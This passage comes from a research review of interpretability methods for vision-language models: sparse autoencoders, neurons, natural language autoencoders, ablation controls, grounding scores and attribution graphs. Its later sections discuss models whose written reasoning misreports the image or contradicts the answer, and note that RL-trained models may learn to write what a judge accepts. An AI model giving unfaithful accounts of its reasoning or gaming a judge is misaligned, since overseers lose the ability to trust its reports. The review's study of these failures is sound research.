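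These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's. Thirty percent of 131,072 features is about 39,000, nearly ten times as many as the smaller dictionary contained. The common features can recur while most of the rarer ones vary. Peng and colleagues did not compare training runs that differed only in seed, and they mostly matched directions, which Li found insufficient. They also studied vectors for whole texts, so their figures may not apply to the hidden states of image patches.

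The theory also explains why a label can disappear and return as a dictionary grows. A dictionary with room for one feature may learn "pet". One with room for two learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single feature is active on all pets. One with room for three can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat". Peng and colleagues found this pattern for words beginning with "a". A general "bowl" feature could likewise split into soup bowls and fruit bowls in a medium-sized dictionary, and a reader would then miss connections they could see in a smaller or larger one.

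For images, they report only that some color features also worked across color codes, written descriptions and pictures. This is encouraging, but colors are common and easy to define. For "bowl", the direct test is to train several dictionaries on the vision-language model and check whether the feature recurs, with similar activations on image patches and text.

### Doing without a dictionary

Neurons avoid the problem of seeds because they are part of the model, so everyone who studies it finds the same ones. In an audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 7% of neurons have two related jobs, 2% to 4% remain unexplained, and nearly all the rest have one main job, again counting positive and negative activations separately. Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish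 passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this is an easy test because most random text has nothing to do with the description. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's activations with ones predicted from its description, which undid 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

*SAEBench* found that sparse features were significantly easier to label than neurons in Google's Gemma models. Cammarata attributes such results partly to weak tools for studying neurons. Researchers may also disagree because they include different amounts of a neuron's activation range. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so they concentrate on strong activations. This simplifies descriptions and is reasonable if the weak activations matter little.

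Cammarata's evidence for images comes from an improved version of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, in which 99% to 100% of neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. That model doesn't process text. In a vision-language model, the same neurons process image patches and words, so a neuron could already be a shared feature. But Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once is about language. A neuron that represents one clear concept in text might represent a different one in images, so its label would need the same two tests as "bowl".

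Natural language autoencoders replace the list of features with sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers train one copy of a language model to describe a hidden state h in words and another to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Both are trained to minimize

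‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V writes the description and R reconstructs the hidden state. The two copies first learn from summaries of text, which gives them a readable style, and reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that allow better reconstruction. The finished versions explain 60% to 80% of the variance.

The descriptions can express relations that a single label cannot, such as "a bowl that is about to fall off the table". They can also be false. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. A description with false statements can still have a low reconstruction loss, because a wrong detail can carry useful information about the topic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated across neighboring tokens were more likely to be correct.

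They trained on hidden states from text and report no results for images. Researchers could train the same system on image tokens and compare its description of an image patch with its description of the sentence about that patch, even if the two don't share a direction. But a system that has learned what kitchens usually contain might describe a spoon that isn't there, and seeing the spoon in descriptions of several patches would not confirm it if every patch suggested a kitchen. A better test would be to edit the spoon out of a photograph that contains one and check whether it disappears from the description.

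## Do the shared features cause the model's answers?

A feature accurately labeled "bowl" can be active on both a pictured bowl and the word "bowl" without affecting the model's answer. The model may rely on other features that carry the same information, or it may guess "a bowl" because the question mentions a kitchen table. Testing whether the feature affects the answer requires ablating or steering it.

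### Removing a feature and adding one

One formula covers the most common interventions. If a feature has direction d and activation z on a token with hidden state h, the edited hidden state is

h′ = h + (λ − 1) z d

Setting λ to 0 removes the feature's contribution (ablation), setting it to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 2 doubles the contribution. The model then runs its remaining layers on h′.

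Ablation tests whether the model needs the feature to give its answer (necessity). Steering tests whether the feature can produce an answer that the model would not otherwise give (sufficiency). A strict sufficiency test adds the feature where it is absent, such as adding "bowl" to a patch of bare table. Scaling the feature's activation can't do this, because the activation there is zero. Researchers instead add αd, where d is the feature's direction and α is a strength they have to choose. Li prefers ablation because it has no strength to tune.

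If ablating a feature has no effect, the model may have another way to produce the same answer. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word or word piece, which makes the expected effect of removing one clear. Deleting such features lowered the model's score for the token in 178 of 208 combinations of layer and other settings. But with one family of dictionaries, LlamaScope, the token recovered in 96% to 98% of cases, with its rank among the model's predictions ending up within a factor of two of where it had started.

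### What to compare the change with

Ablation can also change an answer just by damaging the hidden state, so researchers need to compare it with ablating other features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) made this comparison for nine features that seemed to help a language model pick up a task from examples in its prompt. On questions the model had answered correctly, ablating all nine lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other features that were about as strong and as frequently active lowered it only to 93.6% on average.

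The control should also change the hidden state by the same amount. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares each ablation with the removal of a contribution of similar size at the same token. But changes of equal size in the hidden state can differ in strength, because later layers respond more to some directions than to others. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by transferring features between sentences with singular and plural subjects, to see if the model would switch between "is" and "are". They compared two ways of calculating the activations from the same dictionary. The standard way switched the model's preference in 175 of 304 cases. When the researchers scaled the alternative change to the same total length as the standard one, it failed to produce 11 of those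 switches. When they scaled it to shift the model's whole output distribution by the same amount, it produced all of them. Because this second kind of matching uses the outputs under study, Zhang and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic.

The autoencoder's reconstruction error can also cause damage. In the toy example from the start of this report, the patch of the white bowl had hidden state (2.1, 0.9, −0.1) and reconstruction (2.1, 0.9, 0). Subtracting "bowl" from the hidden state gives (0, 0.9, −0.1). Subtracting it from the reconstruction gives (0, 0.9, 0), which also erases whatever the −0.1 stood for. When Rajaram and colleagues replaced LLaVA-NeXT's hidden states with reconstructions, accuracy on questions about images fell slightly if they replaced only the image tokens' states, and fell to near chance if they replaced those of all tokens. An ablation that also swaps in the reconstruction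 therefore needs to be compared with a run that uses the reconstruction alone.

Even a well-controlled effect from editing a feature doesn't prove that the autoencoder found the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether editing features could change one attribute of a subject without changing others. Autoencoders with frozen random feature directions did about as well as fully trained ones. A successful edit shows that the direction affects the output, but many other directions might have the same effect.

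### One dictionary for answers with and without reasoning

The most direct test of whether shared features affect a model's answers comes from text-only models. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang and colleagues compared direct answers with answers given after a chain of thought. They encoded the hidden state at the answer position in each run and kept only questions on which the two answers agreed.

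Let aᵢ be the activation of feature i in the direct run and bᵢ its activation after reasoning, with A and B the sets of features active in each. Three measures describe the overlap. One is the IoU of A and B, also called the Jaccard similarity. The other two are

Weighted similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Recall = Σ_{i∈A} bᵢ / Σ_{i∈A} aᵢ

Suppose a model is asked what people eat soup from. The direct run and the run with reasoning both activate "bowl" at 2 and "food" at 1. The direct run also activates "question" at 1, while the run with reasoning also activates "conclusion" at 1. The weighted similarity is 5/6, or 0.83, the Jaccard similarity is 2/4, or 0.5, and the recall is 3/4, or 0.75. The weighted similarity is highest because the runs share the strongest feature.

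The causal measure is the drop in the probability of the model's answer y when the shared features are removed from the direct run:

h′ = h − Σ_{i∈A∩B} aᵢdᵢ

Δp = P(y | h) − P(y | h′)

If the answer "bowl" has a probability of 0.9 before the ablation and 0.3 after it, Δp is 0.6.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, using existing dictionaries at every layer. The questions came from GSM8K (school math), LogiQA (logical reasoning), and OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy (science). Averaged over layers, Δp ranged from 0.04 for Llama on GSM8K to 0.92 for Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy.

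The table compares this ablation with three others on ARC-Easy. Two removed randomly chosen features that were active only in the direct run, one matching the shared set in number and the other in the size of the change. The third removed the strongest features of the direct run, again matching the shared set in number.

| Model | Shared features | Unshared, same number | Unshared, same size of change | Strongest features |
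|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.82 |

Shared features clearly matter more than unshared ones, except perhaps in Llama. In a sufficiency test, replacing the whole hidden state with only the shared features fully restored the answer's probability on average, while using the same number of random features from the direct run restored 45%.

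### What the shared features might be doing

The last column of the table shows that removing the strongest features does about as much damage as removing the shared ones. The two sets probably overlap a lot, and strength alone, rather than sharing, could explain the damage. A better control would compare shared and unshared features of equal strength, but there may be too few strong unshared features.

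There are often too few unshared features of any strength to match the number of shared ones. On ARC-Easy, Llama averaged 13.5 shared features but only 5.2 that were active just in the direct run, so the "same number" control could not remove as many features. The average shared set was larger than the unshared one in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. If the control removed all of Llama's unshared features, each did slightly more damage on average than each shared feature. Matching the size of the change is difficult for the same reason, because a few weak features may not add up to a large enough contribution.

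A further control suggests that reconstruction error may contribute a little to the measured drops. The researchers ablated features that are active only after reasoning. These features have zero activation in the direct run, so by the formula removing them should change nothing, yet the average drops ranged from 0.01 to 0.10. The paper's overview figure, unlike the formula, shows the ablation acting on the reconstructed hidden state, which could explain these drops. They are small compared with an effect of 0.92, but for Llama on OpenbookQA the drop was 0.07 in this control and only 0.28 when the shared features were ablated.

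It is also unclear whether the shared features are involved in reasoning. Both runs are about to produce the same answer, so some shared features may only prepare the model to write "B". Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out by finding the features that each letter activates when the model reads it alone, then leaving those out of the ablation. The effect barely changed. But the features active when a model reads "B" may not be the ones that make it write "B". Swapping the order of the options would be a better test, because it should change the features for the letter but not those for the content.

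Keeping only questions with matching answers also excludes the cases in which reasoning changed the model's answer, where the written reasoning most obviously matters. This choice makes sense for comparing the two runs, but a high Δp doesn't show that the chain of thought was necessary for the answer.

### Why overlap is a poor guide

For each model and dataset, the researchers split the questions at the median weighted similarity and at the median Δp. They then calculated the lift:

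lift = P(large effect | high overlap) / P(large effect)

The average lift was 1.08, the 8% increase mentioned earlier. About half of all questions count as having a large effect by definition, so roughly 54 of every 100 questions with high overlap had one. For Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K, the lift was 0.94, so questions with high overlap were slightly less likely to have a large effect.

Changing the dictionary can also greatly alter which questions seem to have high overlap, while leaving the causal results almost intact. When the researchers made Qwen3-8B's dictionary sparser and repeated the LogiQA test, the new and original Δp values for individual questions had a correlation of 0.94. For Jaccard similarity, the correlation was only 0.38.

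The effect also varies by layer. On ARC-Easy, Llama's effect averaged 0.37 across layers but reached about 0.8 at layer 24. Wang and colleagues suggest reporting either the peak or the average, but only the average avoids choosing the best-looking layer after seeing the results.

They also report that some causally important shared features never appear in the written reasoning. In one example, Gemma-2-9B answered a LogiQA question about threats to Chinese folk art. One shared feature at layer 21 was labeled as relating to exam texts translated from Chinese into English, but there was nothing about translation in the reasoning. Ablating the shared features at that layer lowered the answer's probability by 0.36.

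However, that figure is for the entire shared set, which averaged 57 features for this model and dataset. The researchers picked the listed features by hand and did not ablate them individually, so the translation feature may have contributed nothing. Some omissions are also unavoidable, since no one would want a chain of thought that named all 57 features. To show that an omission is misleading, researchers would need to find a single feature that changes the answer and would matter to a reader, like the marks pointing to a wrong option in Rahimiakbar and colleagues' polygons.

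### Spatial features on the text tokens of a vision-language model

In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) ablated features in LLaVA-More, a vision-language model built on Llama-3.1-8B. They looked for features that had changed during multimodal training and became more active on questions about spatial relations. They then removed these features one at a time from the text tokens, but not the image tokens, and tested the model on statements about where objects are in a picture.

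Ablating any one of the six features with the largest effects lowered accuracy on the matching relation by 8 to 16 points. For example, ablating a feature for "above" lowered it by 15.5 points. Accuracy on general yes/no questions about images never fell by more than a point. Ablating random features from the same layer had effects ranging from a 1.7-point drop to a 1.1-point gain.

This is good evidence that single directions on text tokens can matter for a visual task, but the figures probably overstate how much. The researchers tested each feature on the examples that activated it most strongly, and the six are those with the largest drops. The random control is also weak. Naghashyar and colleagues removed everything that lay along a feature's direction v:

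h′ = h − (h · v) v

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts for about 1/4,096 of a hidden state's squared length on average. A feature chosen because it is strongly active accounts for much more, so removing it changes the hidden state more than removing a random direction does. A fairer control would remove an equally active feature that represents something else, such as color.

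The experiment also doesn't show where the spatial information came from. A feature on the text tokens could depend on the picture, the word "above" or both. The researchers kept only features that stayed active under a neutral question, so these features are less likely to depend on the wording alone. They did not test whether the same features mattered on the image tokens.

### "Visual thought circuits" on image tokens

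Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, edited image tokens directly. The main experiments used Qwen3-VL-8B and simple generated pictures of colored shapes on a 4 × 4 grid. There were seven types of question, including counting, comparing and completing a pattern.

To choose a layer, Zhou averaged the hidden states over all tokens and trained a linear classifier to identify the type of question. It was most accurate at layer 21 (99.4%, compared with 14.3% for guessing). The model therefore distinguishes the types of question at that layer, but the wording of a question also reveals its type, since a question that begins "How many" is about counting regardless of the picture.

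Zhou then trained a TopK autoencoder with 32,768 features at layer 21 and selected two sets of features. The "pattern" features were more active on one type of task than on the others, and the "global" features were more active during complex reasoning than during plain captioning. The interventions applied the scaling formula from the start of this section to image tokens only.

Zeroing the pattern set changed 57% of the model's answers, and zeroing both sets changed 77%. Zhou takes this as proof that the features are necessary. But the paper gives no figure for zeroing random features, although it lists random sets among its controls. It also doesn't report the model's accuracy after zeroing. Five of the seven task types consist of yes/no questions, and a model that could only guess would change about half of its answers to those. The 57% could therefore reflect general damage to the model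 as easily as the loss of specific visual concepts.

By the formula, ablating a feature subtracts the same vector that doubling it adds, so the two changes are equally large. Yet doubling the pattern set changed only 11% of answers. Perhaps removing information disrupts the model more than exaggerating it does. But the ablation code may also have done something not in the formula, such as replacing the hidden states with their reconstructions, which is another reason to want that control.

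### Do useful features add up?

Zhou's main claim is about composability, or whether features that help separately also help together. If A and B are two sets of features and Δ is the change in accuracy from strengthening them, the interaction is

I = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

A value near zero means that the effects simply add up, and a negative value means that the sets interfere with each other.

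The table shows the reported effects in percentage points and the share of answers that changed. The shuffled control used other features in place of the selected ones. The last four rows show results for the same features on existing benchmarks: statements about pairs of photographs (NLVR2), spatial relations (VSR), whether a picture supports a sentence (SNLI-VE), and questions about computer-generated scenes (CLEVR).

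| Test | Pattern set, λ = 2: accuracy | Answers changed | Both sets, λ = 0.5: accuracy | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | +1.03 | 10.97% | −1.67 | 14.73% |
| Shuffled control | −0.77 | 15.41% | −0.67 | 14.73% |
| NLVR2 | +2.54 | 4.83% | −6.29 | 6.72% |
| VSR | +1.37 | 11.50% | −4.53 | 14.17% |
| SNLI-VE | −0.33 | 5.35% | −3.18 | 11.31% |
| CLEVR | +1.53 | 21.50% | −2.68 | 22.36% |

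Zhou concludes that strengthening one set helps a little and that combining the two sets does harm. But the two interventions go in opposite directions, since the formula doubles the features at λ = 2 and halves them at λ = 0.5. Zhou chose 0.5 because it matched the size of the change made to the pattern set. By the formula, λ = 1.5 would match that size equally well and strengthen both sets.

If the formula is right, interference isn't needed to explain the results. Even if the features' effects add up exactly, strengthening useful features should improve the model's answers and weakening them should make the answers worse. Readers can't calculate the interaction anyway, because the paper reports no result for the global set alone.

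Another reason for doubt is that shuffled features changed 14.73% of answers on the generated pictures, the same share as the real union of the two sets. The real union lowered accuracy by one point more than the shuffled features did in the main test of 600 questions per run, but with 1,000 questions it lowered accuracy by only 0.62 points, about the same as the control. The evidence for the pattern set is somewhat better, since strengthening it raised accuracy by about a point while strengthening shuffled features lowered it. On NLVR2, the gain of 2.54 points over 1,500 examples is too large to be sampling noise, but that benchmark has no shuffled control.

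Results from layer 10 suggest that the code and the formula differ. At λ = 1, the formula leaves every hidden state unchanged, but at layer 10 accuracy fell by 16 points and a third of the answers changed. One possible cause is reconstruction error. Zhou reports that all interventions reused the same trained autoencoder, and the error would be severe if the one trained at layer 21 was applied to layer 10. If the code instead added the features' directions multiplied by λ, a value of 0.5 would strengthen both sets after all, and the comparison would be closer to the one Zhou describes. It is unclear from the paper which of these happened.

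Zhou's explanation for the interference doesn't fit the reported geometry either. Zhou argues that the average contributions of the two sets cancel, leaving hardly any signal, but this would require a cosine similarity close to −1, and the reported value is −0.33. Two vectors of length 1 with that similarity have a sum of length √(2 − 0.66), or 1.16, which is longer than either alone. The combined vector reported in an appendix is about twice as long as a single one.

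The effects of removing real features one at a time may well not add up to the effect of removing them together. Cho and colleagues' results suggest that two features can back each other up, in which case removing either one may do nothing while removing both changes the answer. Measuring the separate effects of "white", "round" and "bowl" therefore doesn't show what the three do together. To find out, researchers would also have to remove each pair and all three at once.

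### The missing test for images and reasoning

In text-only models, the shared features as a group clearly affect the answer, but it is unclear whether they do so because they are shared. In LLaVA-More, individual features on text tokens seem to affect answers to spatial questions about pictures. Zhou's experiments show that editing image tokens at layer 21 can change Qwen3-VL's answers, so the model still uses those tokens more than halfway through its 36 layers. The experiments don't show that the selected features matter more than others. VISTA's edits to image tokens had more convincing effects, but its model was trained to make such edits possible.

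None of these experiments follows one feature from the picture through the written reasoning to the answer. Shu and Li's interventions on matched image and text units in LLaVA come closest, but the model in those tests generated text about a picture without first writing a chain of thought.

This test requires a second dictionary at a later layer, because an image token's hidden state at layer 16 can influence text tokens only from layer 17 onward. If researchers ablate "bowl" on the image tokens at layer 16, the "bowl" feature on the reasoning tokens at layer 16 will stay the same, however much the model relies on the picture. They also need a way to identify the "bowl" feature in the second dictionary. Attribution graphs, which estimate how features in one layer affect features in the next, are one way to connect the two features.

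With both dictionaries, researchers could keep the written reasoning fixed and ablate "bowl" on the image tokens. If the probability of the right answer fell from 0.9 to 0.5, they would repeat the ablation but restore the later "bowl" feature on the reasoning tokens to its original activation. A recovery to 0.8 would mean that 0.3 of the lost 0.4, or three quarters of the effect, can pass through that feature. If the probability stayed at 0.5, the information probably reached the answer some other way. Restoring an unrelated feature by the same amount should not raise the probability.

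The fixed text still contains the word "bowl", so the researchers should also let the model write its reasoning again after the ablation. If the model describes a plate and answers "a plate", the feature on the image affects both the reasoning and the answer. If it still describes a bowl, the description probably came from other features or from what the model has learned about what kitchens usually contain.

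## Can the features show where written reasoning departs from the image?

A model that writes "the mug is white" about a blue mug may have failed to encode the color, or it may have encoded blue and written "white" anyway. If sparse features show what the model encoded on the image tokens, comparing them with the text could reveal which happened.

### Missing a difference and misreporting it

*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,000 pairs of nearly identical photographs to separate these failures. GPT-4o planned small edits (a new color, a missing object or a changed position), an image-editing network made them, and people checked the results. General knowledge doesn't help a model guess what changed, so the model has to compare the pictures to describe the change correctly.

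One test asks a model whether two images are the same and, separately, whether they are different. A model that says yes to both has contradicted itself. GPT-4o did so for 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones, and Claude 4.5 Haiku for 16.5% and 37.5%. Lv and colleagues conclude that models guess when they are unsure of what is in the picture. But seven of the nine open models contradicted themselves less often on hard pairs than on easy ones, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate falling from 23.0% to 12.2%. This is probably because a model that misses a difference entirely will call the images the same both times, which is wrong but consistent.

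The researchers also tested pairs with two to five differences. The table shows how often five of the 12 models noticed any difference, how accurately they named the changed objects, and how well their written reasoning matched the real differences. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | Noticed a difference | Named the right objects (F1) | Reasoning matched the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 92.5 | 69.6 | 58.3 |
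| Qwen3-VL-235B | 90.1 | 60.9 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 82.0 | 55.6 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.7 | 62.8 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.8 | 38.3 | 29.5 |

Most of the gap between the first and last columns, which Lv and colleagues describe as "seeing but lying", may come from incomplete perception. Noticing that something changed is much easier than identifying every change, and GLM-4.5V had already lost 23 of the 34 points by the middle column, when it named the objects. However, the scores aren't strictly comparable across columns.

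To diagnose individual cases, the researchers compared the model's attention with its text. In "perceptual blindness", the model pays almost no attention to the changed region. In "perception-reasoning dissociation", it attends to the right region but describes it wrongly. However, attention to a blue mug shows only that the model took some information from those patches, which might have been the mug's shape rather than its color. A "blue" feature active on the mug would be better evidence that the model encoded the color but wrote something else.

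### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

Reinforcement learning can make answers more accurate while leaving the reasoning poor. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on spatial questions, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. The model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 64.2% to 65.2%, but in 26.1% of cases the answer didn't follow from the reasoning. In one example, the model concluded "lamp" in its reasoning but then gave the correct answer, "box".

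A language model judged consistency from the text alone. A vision-language model judged grounding by checking each sentence that made a claim about the picture, and it found 72.7% of these claims accurate. The two measures can differ because a model can describe a picture wrongly and still give an answer that matches its description.

Simply adding these scores to the reward made the reasoning more consistent but the answers less accurate. Kancheti and colleagues instead set a minimum, τ, for each score and adjusted its weight λ after every batch:

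λ ← λ + η(τ − c)

Here c is the batch's average score, η sets the size of the adjustment, and λ stays between zero and a maximum. The weight grows while the model's score is below the minimum and shrinks once the score is above it. According to the paper's abstract, this cut inconsistency from 24.5% to 1.7%, improved grounding by 13% and made answers more accurate than ordinary training did.

The reward and the measurement use the same definition, so the model may partly have learned to write what a judge accepts. The scores also don't measure faithfulness, because they compare the text with the image and the answer but not with the model's computation.

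Language-model judges also have biases. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) added stock openings and hedges such as "appears to be" to 96 answers about images, without changing the claims. Three judges all gave the edited answers higher scores, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on average.

### Scoring a response by its shared features

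Liang and colleagues replace the judge with a count of shared features. Their dictionary has three parts. One can activate only on image tokens, another only on text tokens, and the third on both. The text-only part can absorb hedging and other stylistic choices, and the image-only part can absorb visual detail that captions leave out.

A dictionary divided in this way could still use the third part for unrelated things in images and text, so the researchers add an alignment loss. For each example s, they average every shared feature over the image tokens and over the text tokens, then standardize the averages across the batch to get vᵢ(s) and tᵢ(s). The loss uses the correlations between them:

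Cᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₛ vᵢ(s) tⱼ(s)

L_align = meanᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ meanᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

The first term is lowest when each feature's activations on images and on their texts rise and fall together. The second penalizes features that duplicate one another. As with VL-SAE, the agreement between images and texts comes from training, but that matters less here because the aim is a useful score.

If S_T is the set of shared features active anywhere in the response and S_V the set active anywhere in the image, the score is

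grounding = |S_V ∩ S_T| / |S_T|

A shorter response can score higher than a longer one even when both are true. Suppose a picture shows a bowl and a spoon. The response "a bowl" activates 12 shared features, 11 of which are also active on the image, so it scores 0.92. The response "a bowl and a spoon" activates 20, of which 17 are also active on the image, so it scores 0.85.

The score detects invented objects. Liang and colleagues took over 2,000 accurate captions and replaced one object in each with something absent from the picture. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the score identified the accurate caption 94.3% of the time when the replacement was random and 88.4% when it was plausible, such as a knife in place of a fork. A language-model judge did so 81.6% and 79.3% of the time. The test didn't include CLIP's image–text similarity, an obvious alternative that needs little compute.

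They did include it when they used the scores to train models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The table compares ways of choosing the preferred response. "Invented" is the percentage of responses on the Object HalBench test that mention at least one object not in the picture. "Covered" is the percentage of objects in the picture that the responses mention, measured on the AMBER test.

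| Source of preferences | LLaVA-1.5-7B: invented | Covered | LLaVA-1.5-13B: invented | Covered | InternVL3-8B: invented | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.7 | 51.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 71.2 |
| Language-model judge | 43.7 | 54.3 | 41.3 | 54.8 | 30.3 | 71.2 |
| CLIP similarity | 42.3 | 55.3 | 45.7 | 55.5 | 26.7 | 72.3 |
| SAE-V weights | 59.3 | 54.1 | 51.0 | 53.6 | 28.7 | 70.2 |
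| CLIP and model likelihood (DA-DPO) | 51.3 | 53.5 | 46.7 | 53.6 | 30.3 | 71.1 |
| Grounding score | 18.7 | 48.0 | 26.7 | 49.6 | 21.0 | 72.5 |

The grounding score reduced invented objects the most in all three models, but the two LLaVA models also mentioned fewer real ones, partly because of response length. For the smaller LLaVA model, the preferred response was the shorter one in 76% of pairs. When the model generated both responses itself, their lengths were more similar, and its coverage of real objects no longer fell. It then invented objects in 23.0% of responses, compared with 42.3% after training on a judge's preferences, while coverage was about equal (51.0% and 50.8%). Among images for which both versions named the same real objects, the share of responses with invented content was still about half as large (15.8% versus 31.7%).

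Shared features don't work well for this by default. The smaller LLaVA model performed worse after training on pairs labeled with SAE-V's cross-modal weights than it did without training. When Liang and colleagues removed the image-only and text-only parts of their dictionary, the rate of invented objects rose from 23.0% to 42.3%, the same rate as with the judge. The advantage also shrinks with other training methods. Under a variant of DPO that also compares images, InternVL3-8B invented objects in 28.3% of responses with the grounding score and 28.7% with CLIP similarity.

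The score also doesn't measure where things are. If the reasoning places the bowl to the left of a plate and the picture shows it on the right, the "bowl" and "plate" features are still active on both. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated mainly objects, and suggest that sentences with the same objects in different relations might activate different features, but they haven't tested this.

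Tests that use no sparse features can target such errors directly. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) gives the example of a boy with a blue umbrella and a woman with a red one. A close-up of the red umbrella should make "red" more likely when the question is about the woman, but not when it is about the boy. The paper's benchmark has 28,000 such problems, and a subset includes matched changes to the question and evidence. One measure, effect transfer, compares the boost to the newly correct answer after such a change with the boost the evidence originally gave the old answer. The researchers' own system for feeding visual evidence into a model's answer scored 0.651, against 0.512 for a control of the same capacity. They also found that a system can gain accuracy from visual evidence without directing its effect to the right answer.

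### A lower error rate is not an explanation

*NeuronEye* (2026) describes two methods, SAVE and SSL, that use sparse features to suppress hallucinations as the model writes. Both find directions associated with hallucination and suppress them throughout the response, whatever the question. Like preference training, this can make errors less common without explaining why a particular error occurred.

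In the earlier example, LLaVA 1.5 added a refrigerator to its description of a kitchen that had none. A low grounding score might flag the word, but it wouldn't show why the model wrote it. The ovens in the picture might have activated a general "kitchen" feature, or the model might have continued a familiar list of appliances. To find out which happened, researchers have to trace the computation from the picture to the word "refrigerator".

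### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder isn't ideal for following a computation because it describes hidden states one at a time, not the steps between them. After attention, each layer of a language model runs a small network called an MLP on each token separately. A transcoder imitates the MLP. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but its target is the MLP's output instead of its own input x:

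z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc))

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Each feature has one direction that it reads from the MLP's input and another that it writes to the output. Researchers train a transcoder for each layer to replace its MLP. They track the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce as a separate "error node".

The next step is to run the model on one picture and prompt, then freeze everything nonlinear at the values from that run, including the attention weights. What remains is linear, so each feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error nodes. An attribution graph draws these contributions as edges. The edge from source feature s to target feature t is

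A(s → t) = aₛ · (dₛᵀ J eₜ)

where aₛ is the activation of the source, dₛ is the direction it writes, and eₜ is the direction the target reads. The matrix J describes how the frozen network carries a change from the source's position and layer to the target's.

Suppose a "bowl" feature has an activation of 2 on an image patch, and dₛᵀ J eₜ is 0.3 for a later "bowl" feature on the written word. The edge between them is then 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the word's own embedding contributes 0.5 and an error node contributes 0.1, the total is 1.2, and half of it comes from the image, which could not be determined just by finding the same feature in both places.

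Because the attention is frozen, the graph can show what information moved from the patch to the word, but not why the model attended to that patch. It therefore can't fully explain perceptual blindness, in which the model doesn't attend to the important region.

### Tracing a hand with six fingers

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies this method to Gemma 3 4B. The researchers trained 34 transcoders, with about 5.6 million features in all and 48 active per token in each layer. They traced short completions, such as "This is the planet" after a picture of Mars, but no chains of thought.

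In one case, the picture shows a hand with six fingers, and the model completes "The number of fingers in the image is" with 5. The graph contains a path from the image to the answer through a visual feature for hands linked to the number five. The researchers found no feature for six or for six objects. The model rates "6" no higher than unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. It does have features for groups of three objects, so it can represent some counts.

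This is a plausible explanation of an individual error, since the model seems to answer from what hands usually look like instead of counting. But it doesn't show which of the two failures Lv and colleagues suggest occurred. The vision encoder may have represented the sixth finger too weakly, or the language model may not have used it. Strengthening and weakening the "hand" feature would help distinguish between them. If the model answered "6" with that feature removed, the count must have been available.

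The paper's most detailed intervention concerns planets instead. The researchers suppressed the middle-layer visual features for Mars and switched on the ones they had found with a picture of Earth. Later features and the final answer then changed to Earth. This is good evidence that the features can change the answer, but it is one example, the researchers judged it by inspection, and they ran it on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs. Comparing it with interventions on other features, as described in the previous section, would show how specific the effect is.

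Much of the method also depends on human judgment. Experts label the features from the examples that activate them, then group similar features by hand to form a circuit. The researchers say that so much manual work makes quantitative evaluation difficult. To clarify the features for a picture of a sea otter, they added 30 more sea otter pictures to the examples. The extra pictures can make a label more precise, but they could also make a feature for wet fur look like one for sea otters.

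Methods that treat a missing feature as a sign of hallucination could miss some cases, because an image can activate features for things it doesn't show. The picture of Mars activated features for space shuttles, and the sea otter activated a feature for sea lions. If the model had then described a shuttle beside the planet, its "shuttle" feature would have been active on both the image and the text, and a score like Liang and colleagues' could have counted the invented shuttle as grounded. The model may make such associations precisely when it is about to hallucinate.

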